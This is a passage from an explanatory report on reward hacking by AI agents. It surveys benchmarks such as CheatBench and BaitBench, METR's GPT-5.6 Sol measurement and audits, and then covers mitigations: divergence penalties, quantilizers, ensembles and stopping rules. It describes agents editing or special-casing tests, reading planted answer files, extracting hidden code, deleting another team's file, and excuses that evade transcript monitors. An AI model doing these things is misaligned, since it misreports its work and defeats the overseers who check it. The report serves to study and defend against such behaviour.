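GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests alone, as instructed, but wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value, where the agents had no tools and a single file to write, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

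Cheating rates depended heavily on the setup. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests when given the loosest instructions, and on 1% when given the strictest. On SWE-bench, a similar change in instructions only lowered its rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand a faulty task to a person worked much better there. It cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

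Since every pass is a known cheat, the tasks can also be used to test cheating monitors. Zhong and colleagues had language models read the transcripts, and these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case the monitors missed, the agent had justified its code as "backward compatibility".

The method counts only cheating that succeeds, and it can't show how an agent behaves when honest work is difficult but possible. Phan and colleagues add that an agent may take contradictory tests for a mistake, fix them and say so, which isn't the same as cheating. This objection is weaker for runs where the agents were told to stop, but it still affects what a high rate means. The developer of the office's agent could avoid much of this ambiguity by assigning a repair that depends on a missing file, then checking whether a report that claims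 success scores better than one that admits failure.

### Shortcuts that don't carry over

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task that they can do honestly or with a planted shortcut. The agents write programs that predict one column of a data table from the others, and can check them on a public test set as often as they like. The shortcut works on that set but not on a held-out set that the agents never see.

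In one of the three tasks, each record comes from a source, such as a device, that shifts its values by an amount the other columns can't predict. The same sources appear in the training data and the public set, so a program can look up a source's past values, but the held-out set has only new sources.

Suppose the shift has a variance of 4 and the remaining noise has a variance of 0.25. A program that learns everything predictable without looking up past values has a typical error of √4.25, or about 2.1, on either set. Looking up past values reduces the error to about 0.5 on the public set, but the error on the held-out set is still at least 2.1, and this gap reveals the shortcut.

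The second task's training data includes planted near-copies of the test records. In the third, the labels are set by coin flips, so a program that doesn't cheat should average 50% accuracy.

Two language model judges classed 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with devices, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with coin flips. Warning the agents against such shortcuts lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. The warning lowered GPT-5.4's rate most, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose.

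Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. But Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, which gave it few chances to cheat in them. In the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

On the two tasks that measure the size of the error, the median gap between the sets was 1.005 for runs judged to be hacking and 0.012 for the rest. Prasad and colleagues caution that this doesn't independently confirm the judgements, because the judges had seen the held-out scores. Still, a developer can compute the gap without reading any transcripts.

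A held-out set can't reveal a flaw that affects both sets equally. If the office's score overrates long summaries, it will overrate them on new reports too, so there will be no gap between the two sets' scores. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally, whereas a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

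### Hidden markers

A *canary* is a random string that evaluators hide where an honest solver has no reason to look, such as in a file of answers. Developers already put canaries in datasets so they can check later whether a model was trained on that data. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose also putting them in anything an agent might read during a test. If the agent's output contains the string, the agent has reached something off limits and its score can't be trusted.

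An agent is very unlikely to produce 20 particular random letters by chance, so a match is strong evidence that it had access to the answers. An agent that prints every file in a folder could pick up the marker without looking for answers, so a match doesn't prove intent. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't have access, because it might use the answers and leave out the marker. Evaluators should therefore also log which files it opens. Markers also can't catch exploits that require no secret information, such as using a stock phrase that the reward model overrates. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue for the method but don't report a trial of it.

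### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 a team at Berkeley published the results of a deliberate attempt to break eight existing agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, without solving any of the tasks, the team's exploit agent scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (which tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer). Abdelnabi and colleagues cite what is probably the same audit and name SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks that agents could exploit completely.

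So an agent can get a perfect score on these benchmarks without the ability they are meant to measure. This problem is separate from the faulty test cases in SWE-bench, which mismark code written in good faith. The audit doesn't show that any published score came from cheating, because its agent was built to exploit the benchmarks. Someone would have to read what the agents behind the published scores did to find out whether they cheated.

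*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security company Dreadnode, examined each of 1,518 runs by 22 models on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the models passed only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating.

Kouremetis contrasts this with two earlier audits of Cybench, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The first figure includes failed runs, and the audits may have covered different models, so differences in how carefully they searched may not explain the whole gap. But a gap this large is a good reason to ask how an audit searched before accepting its finding of almost no cheating.

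### What CheatBench measures

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, released CheatBench in September 2026 to measure how often agents take opportunities to cheat. Each task sets an expectation of honest work, gives the agent an opportunity to get round it and precisely defines what counts as cheating. In one, the agent enters a tournament in which players use visual clues and geographic knowledge to work out where a photograph was taken. The photograph's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Noticing this is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even though the prompt doesn't forbid it. Phan and colleagues leave most prohibitions unstated because employers and teachers don't list every way to cheat either.

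In several tasks, honest work can't succeed, though the agents don't know this. The checker for the photographs compares answers with random coordinates instead of the real location, and the checker for a protein design task accepts only sequences from the planted file. The agents' cheating rates therefore measure how often they cheat when honest attempts keep failing, which is probably when cheating is most tempting.

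The overall figure is an average over ten categories, four of which appear here (all figures are percentages):

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
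| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 94 | 34 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 40 | 93 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

An agent's rate in one category does little to predict its rate in another. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games but always cheated in knowledge work, such as preparing documents for clients. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same overall rate but nearly opposite results at board games. The average also mixes different kinds of measurement, because the sycophancy category measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's view, rather than a share of runs.

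Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted, not that it is honest. The number of runs limits the conclusion further. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the creative writing category, which has 20 tasks, but an agent that cheats 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never cheating in 20 runs.

Small changes to the setup can also change the results substantially. Adding a sentence that told agents to do their own work cut GPT-6 Astra's overall rate from 47.4% to 4.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. Excluding the sycophancy category, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in its maker's *harness* (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent) and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. A CheatBench figure therefore describes a model in a particular harness with a particular prompt.

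### Why Gray Swan's figures differ

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker at the start of December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

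GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that scored 47% on CheatBench, had the lowest rate, 0.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates for three models that CheatBench also tested. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% (against 11% on CheatBench), Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% (against 78%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% (against 75%). Claude Opus 5.5 scored far below the other two on both tests, but Grok 4.7 had the highest rate of the three on CheatBench and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest on the other test.

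Different scenarios alone could produce gaps of this size. Suppose an agent cheats on 90% of the tasks where it gets stuck and on 2% of the others. If it gets stuck on 80% of a benchmark's tasks, its overall rate is 72.4%. If it gets stuck on 10%, its rate is 10.8%, although it is just as likely to cheat in each situation as before. The definitions also differ. The tracker counts deleting another team's file as reward hacking, but that has little in common with reading a planted answer.

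Astra's two results come from different versions of the model as well as different tests. The three models that took both tests scored 37% to 84% of their CheatBench rate on the tracker. If the older Astra had fallen in that range, its rate on the tracker would have been 17% to 39%, so the change in scenarios probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 0.8%. This is a rough guess, because it rests on only three models. Even if the newer version does cheat less, we can't tell from these figures whether its training made it more honest in general or only in situations that resemble well-known tests.

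New models can also quickly make a headline result out of date. On 22 September 2026, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that Astra had the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, at 48.2%. Phan and colleagues' later table gives Astra almost the same rate, but Claude Opus 5.5 now has the lowest, at 11%. A claim that even the best model cheats about half the time was out of date within weeks, though none of the models it was based on had become more honest.

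### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a system is. METR summarises a model's ability at software work as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

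The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Each way of counting the cheating has a defect. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, which is too low if the model could have solved some of those five honestly. Counting it as success gives 80%, which credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts gives 60%, but from only five tasks, which probably aren't representative.

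Few of METR's tasks are long enough to settle the matter. Only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out, so a few disputed attempts can move the estimate a long way. METR fell back on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.)

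METR had used the same suite of tasks for earlier models. So a metric can stop being useful without changing, because a new system can do something its predecessors couldn't or didn't do.

In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks but in every run of one task from another suite. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on the second suite because it could see the whole scoring function. An average across both suites would have hidden the fact that one task's results were worthless.

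AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, although every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that training methods matter as well as "raw capability". Capability may determine which exploits a model can find, while training affects whether it uses them.

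METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it might become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer such problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected cheating is good news only if the detector still works on the new model.

### Reporting a stress test

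A developer who reports only that nobody managed to break a score has said very little. Readers need to know who tried, how hard and with what. For the agent's quality score, a useful report might contain the following (the details are invented):

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Effort spent | Two engineers worked for three weeks and spent $15,000 on computing. They generated 12,000 attempts and read the 400 with the highest scores. |
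| Strength of the optimiser | They used a newer model than the agent, with the same tools and harness, and told it to cheat. They also trained a copy of the agent for 40,000 updates. |
| Flaws found | They found four, including top marks for a report of tests that the agent never ran. |
| Flaws fixed | They fixed three. The score still overrates long reports. |
| Retest | A second team searched again with the same budget and found one new flaw, which remains open. Experts marked 100 new reports to check that the repaired score still tracks quality. |

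How much a clean result shows depends on the number of attempts. If an exploit never appears in 12,000 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its rate in attempts of that kind is below about 1 in 4,000. At close to that rate, a training run of 320,000 attempts could still include about 80 instances. The calculation also assumes that testers would recognise the exploit in any attempt, including those that nobody read.

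The optimiser used in the test should be at least as strong as the one that will later optimise the score. The test report should name the model, harness and prompt, because changing any of these can change the result as much as it did for Muse Spark.

The number of flaws found is hard to interpret alone, since a long list may mean a bad metric or good testers. Two teams working separately can estimate how many flaws they missed. If one team finds eight flaws, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 12, of which the teams have found ten. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

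Every repair needs a retest, because the repair can leave a variant of the flaw open or damage the score in some other way. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from their agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Retesters should search for new exploits as well as confirm that the old ones fail. If the developer has trained the agent on the stress-test tasks since the last test, the retest needs new tasks, because the agent may have learned to behave well only on those it has seen.

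## Limiting the optimisation and watching for a break

A score that passes its retest may still have flaws that neither team found. The developer can reduce the harm from those flaws by limiting how much training optimises the score and by having people check the agent's work during training. Any limit on optimisation gives up some of its benefit, and setting the limit well requires information about the objective that the score alone can't provide.

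### A bound based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) defines reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy, and also calculates how far a system can move from that policy before reward hacking becomes possible. The calculation starts from *r*, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across everything the base policy does, weighted by how often it does it. For the office, *r* is the correlation between the quality score and a draft's true value across the drafts the model ordinarily writes.

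Their theorem applies to any new policy that never does anything the base policy never does:

*G*/σ ≥ (1/*r*) × (*G*ₚ/σₚ − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)).

*G* is the new policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and *G*ₚ is its gain in average proxy reward. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy (σ or σₚ) puts them on the same scale. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy does each thing to how often the base policy does it, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

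The square root is the most that error could add to the proxy gain. If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals *r* times the true reward plus √(1 − *r*²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no new policy can raise the average of that error above √χ², so error adds at most √(1 − *r*²) · √χ² to the proxy gain. Subtracting that amount from the proxy gain and dividing by *r* gives the theorem.

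For best-of-*n*, χ² is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). With four drafts that is 9/7, so √χ² is 1.13. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner's score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. When *r* is 0.9, the true gain is at least (1.03 − 0.44 × 1.13)/0.9, or 0.59 standard deviations. When *r* is 0.5, it is at least 0.09.

| Drafts | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain, *r* = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, *r* = 0.5 | *r* needed to guarantee any gain |
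|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.66 | −1.13 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | −0.61 | −7.14 | 0.93 |

A negative figure means that the theorem can't rule out a loss. The bound is cautious, and doesn't guarantee a gain even in the earlier example where value and error were both normal with equal variance. There, *r* was 0.71 and picking the best of 100 drafts raised the true value by 1.77. But the bound holds even if the largest errors fall on the worst drafts, a case that the results for independent errors don't cover.

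The theorem also suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ² in training, where λ = σₚ√(1 − *r*²). The penalty is weaker when the proxy is better, with λ equal to 0.44σₚ for *r* = 0.9 and 0.87σₚ for *r* = 0.5. Maximising this quantity doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the base policy may already score highest on it.

### What the penalty should measure

Developers usually penalise KL divergence instead of χ². In Kwa and colleagues' setting, a model that produces drafts with huge errors once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a billion has a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats but a χ² of about 1,000. Best-of-4 has a χ² of 1.29. KL depends on the logarithm of how much more common a behaviour has become, while χ² depends on the ratio itself, so χ² penalises a big increase in rare behaviour much more heavily.

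*Correlated Proxies* also argues for penalising changes in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the choices that two policies make in the same situation. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time was close to the base policy by that comparison, but the patient's glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

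The two comparisons are the same for a model that writes a single answer, but they can differ a lot for the office's agent. If the agent skips a safety check 5% of the time instead of 1%, its individual choices hardly change, but over 50 steps the chance that it skips at least one check rises from 39% to 92%.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in four simulations and on a language model. In the traffic simulation, autonomous cars could raise the average speed (the proxy) by blocking an on-ramp, which left the cars behind them stuck. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered. For the language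 model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one represented the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better, and the units differ between rows):

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
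| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Adding the χ² penalty on occupancy raised the final true reward from below the base policy's to above it in every environment. The penalised policy achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. For the language model, the difference between the χ² and KL penalties was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

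These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty. Choosing it required knowing the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy wouldn't know. However, the χ² and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings. This is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding, because they compared penalised training with unpenalised training that had already gone wrong, not with an unpenalised run stopped at its best point. Their theorem also concerns χ² rather than KL divergence, and it guarantees a minimum gain but doesn't show that a penalty beats stopping early. A KL penalty may therefore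 help limit optimisation even if it doesn't steer the model towards better answers.

### Preparing for the worst reward

A follow-up from April 2026 takes a more cautious approach. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as it can under the worst of them. If *m* is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

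*rm* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *m*²).

For best-of-4 with *r* = 0.9, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 under the older theorem. But both bounds rise above zero only when *m* exceeds √((1 − *r*²)χ²). The new bound therefore gives a better estimate of the gain without increasing the number of drafts the office can use before losing the guarantee of beating the base policy.

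In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues got better worst-case results than the older method and broadly competitive true rewards. The better worst-case results aren't surprising, since they trained for the worst case. In a better test, they drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several levels of correlation for the traffic and pandemic simulations. Their policies had higher average rewards and less variation at most of those levels.

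Neither method can compute χ² exactly, so both estimate it with a second network trained to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the older method had trained this network too little, and its policies still did some things that the base policy never did. The theorem gives no guarantee for such behaviour. Training the network for longer reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network detected no such behaviour, but Liu and colleagues say it may have missed rare events.

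One of their variants assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This assumption makes the worst case less extreme and shows which features a policy neglects. The variant lost its advantage when the true reward included features it had left out, and a developer with an incomplete proxy should expect that situation.

### Stopping early

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and stop training sooner. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far it lies in that direction. θ is the angle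 between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction.

Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, because no action can have a probability below zero. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the true reward may now fall.

If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the true reward's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the path. Once that sum exceeds 90°, at least one possible true reward is falling. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. This threshold is half the maximum rate for θ = 30° and 17% of it for θ = 10°.

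The stopping rule is closely related to the correlation theorem. If we treat *r* as the cosine of θ, then √(1 − *r*²) is sin θ, and both results require the proxy to rise by at least sin θ for each unit of distance. The theorem applies this condition to the whole move away from the base policy, while the stopping rule applies it to each step. They also measure distance differently, because χ² gives much more weight to moves towards behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

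Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the rule prevented every one of those falls. In the other experiments, stopping early could only lose reward. On average, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

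The developer has to supply an upper limit for θ. If the limit is too high, training stops too soon, and if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. In the experiments θ was known exactly, which it never is for a learned score. The developer could estimate θ from expert judgements, but for a large system, calculating how often an agent takes each action in each situation also takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

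### Choosing at random from the top

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*. It describes an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without considering whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would instead rank options from a trusted distribution by proxy score and pick one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 10%, the office could generate 100 drafts and pick one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

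Sampling from the top fraction *q* of the base policy's options, as ranked by the proxy, limits the expected harm even if nobody knows which options are harmful. Options in that fraction become 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen. Let *c*(*y*) ≥ 0 be the harm from option *y* that the proxy misses. The expected harm is the sum of π(*y*)*c*(*y*) over all options. Since π(*y*) is at most π₀(*y*)/*q*, this sum is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm under the base policy π₀. If ordinary drafts do 0.01 units of hidden harm on average, sampling from the top 10% can't raise the average above 0.1.

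The earlier example of a fabricated finding reaches this limit. One draft in 1,000 is flawed, has a true value of −10, and scores above all the others:

| Fraction *q* | Chance of a flawed draft | Average true value otherwise | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 4% | 2.5% | 1.53 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 100% | – | −10 |

Best-of-*n* has a similar safeguard, because it never makes a draft more than *n* times as likely. But a quantilizer gets more value under the same limit. Choosing from the top 10% has an expected value of 1.13, compared with 0.98 for best-of-10, although both make a draft at most ten times as likely.

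The protection depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If a model's ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million attempts, choosing from its top 0.1% could cause one in every thousand. With an agent, the developer has to rank whole plans instead of single steps, because an agent that takes ten steps and picks each from its top 10% could make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely. A quantilizer also gives up solutions that the base policy would almost never produce, which may be the ones the developer hoped optimisation would find.

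### Combining several reward models

Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. A bad answer then scores highly only if every model overrates it. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating a particular kind of bad answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is about 0.03%. If the errors come from something in the data the models share, the chance could still be 20%.

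Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such *ensembles* reduced over-optimisation both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among finished answers. Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in their final training, and both beat a single model. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every model in the ensemble made similar errors, so agreement among the models is weak evidence that an unusual answer is good.

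Ensembles also take more computing power to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, such as attaching several scoring layers to one shared model or averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions. Sharing more of the model saves computing power but can make the errors more similar. In Liu and colleagues' language model experiment, an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy and did worse than their own method in the worst case. They suggest combining the two by using a stronger reward model as the proxy and limiting how far training can exploit it.

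### Who could find the right limit

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which a very capable agent brings about catastrophe. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. In their setting, even a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can be useful if developers limit optimisation by the right amount. The right limit makes the agent safer and also lets it do better than any policy chosen without knowledge of those preferences.

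The proof starts with an agent that chooses at random among policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The proxy reward is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. The agent shifts slightly towards policies with a higher proxy reward by multiplying each policy's probability by *e* to the power of λ times its proxy reward and rescaling. As λ increases from zero, the average true reward at first rises at a rate proportional to the variance of the policies' true values. So a small amount of optimisation helps as long as some policies are better than others.

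The gain may be tiny. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and the proxy identifies the better one 51% of the time. That proxy contains about 0.0003 bits of information, and following it raises the average value from 0.5 to 0.51. The proof constructs a suitable proxy, so it doesn't show that every proxy a developer might have has a useful limit, and it gives no way to find λ.

Someone has to find the limit by comparing the proxy with a gold measure. The office could estimate *r* by having experts mark 400 ordinary drafts, but *r* can depend heavily on cases that the sample misses. Suppose the correlation would be 0.71 except that one draft in 100,000 has a true value of −1,000 and a higher proxy score than all the others. The actual correlation is then about 0.2, but there is a 99.6% chance that the sample contains no such drafts. The office would then wrongly believe it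 had a guarantee for best-of-4.

A developer with enough money can train copies of a system for different lengths of time and have experts find the peak, as described earlier. This is much harder for an outside customer, who may not have access to the base policy or the training process. Searching for the peak this way is also dangerous if going past it could do irreversible harm. The developer then has to approach the limit from below, in isolation, and accept that it may stop well short of the best result.

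Marklund and colleagues also suggest continually updating the proxy as the designer sees what the agent does. The agent could also ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This would reduce the need to get the proxy right in advance, but it would depend on people recognising a bad outcome when they saw one. Marklund and colleagues leave the conditions under which updating would avert catastrophe to future work.

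### Keeping a gold measure out of training

Because nobody can set the limit with certainty, the developer also needs to watch for the point where the score stops tracking the objective. This requires a gold measure that plays no part in training. For example, after every 1,000 updates, experts might check 100 of the agent's attempts at tasks it never trains on.

Even if the developer keeps the experts' marks out of the reward, it still optimises against them if it saves 20 copies of the agent during training and releases the one with the highest expert mark. Suppose all 20 copies are equally good and each average mark has a standard error of 2 points. The chosen copy's mark will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A separate sample, marked only after the developer has chosen a copy, would correct this.

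A growing gap between the proxy and the gold measure is a useful warning sign, but ordinary measurement error can also widen the gap. In the example with equal variances, each extra point of score brought only half a point of extra value, so the gap grew even while optimisation was helping. The gap should cause concern when the gold measure rises less than expected from earlier tests. If the score has risen by 4 points and the gold measure by 0.5 instead of the expected 2, the developer has reason to pause even though the gold measure is still rising.

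The sample size determines how small a fall such an alarm can detect. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 marks has a standard error of 1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4. A fall of 4 points would probably stand out, but a fall of 1 point wouldn't. At 16 attempts per update, the agent would make 16,000 attempts between checks, so reviewers should read the highest-scoring ones as well as a random sample.

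The developer should decide before training who can stop the run and what result would require them to do so. Otherwise good scores may outweigh a warning, as they did with the GPT-4o update. A monitor becomes less informative once developers train systems against it, because training then rewards whatever the monitor misses.

### Why a smooth trend doesn't reassure

Regular checks work best when a proxy fails gradually, but some proxies fail suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied earlier versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose problems. They made agents more capable in several ways, such as giving them larger neural networks. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

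In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks let the car merge. Agents with larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp, because merging slowed down the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never joined the motorway. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have thought the proxy worked, and would have seen no trend suggesting that a larger network would find a different strategy.

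Karwowski and colleagues offer one explanation, based on geometry. A small change in the direction of optimisation can lead training to a different corner of the solid, where the policy behaves quite differently. The true reward can rise steadily until the path turns, then fall.

These were small agents in simulations, so we can't tell from them how often today's language models fail this way. But the results show why a developer shouldn't extrapolate from weaker systems to a stronger one. Gao and colleagues accurately predicted their gold curve over a longer range of *n*, but using the same models throughout. A larger model, a longer time limit or a new tool may give an agent an option that earlier agents didn't have.

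### When approval should lapse

Approval to use a proxy should have an expiry date, and some changes should end it sooner. The correlation *r* depends on both the proxy and the base policy, so a new model can change it even if the score stays the same. METR had a similar problem when it used its existing tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
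| A new or updated model | The score tracks quality on this model's outputs, and the measured peak still applies | Expert marking of new outputs, and the curve of gold score against optimisation |
| New kinds of reports or tasks | The tested cases represent the ones in use | Expert marking of a sample of the new cases |
| A new incentive, such as a bonus for high scores | Errors in the score are accidental | Attempts to game the score by people who know about the incentive |
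| A repair to the score | Earlier results describe the current score | The search for exploits and the check on ordinary cases |

The office should notice the first of these changes when it installs a new model. The others are easier to miss. A vendor may retrain its reward model without telling customers, or a manager may start mentioning the average score in staff reviews, so somebody needs to be responsible for asking about them at fixed intervals. If the approval has lapsed and nobody has repeated the checks, the office should go back to having an analyst compare the drafts without the score, and the developer should suspend training on the score.

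## One proxy judged for two uses

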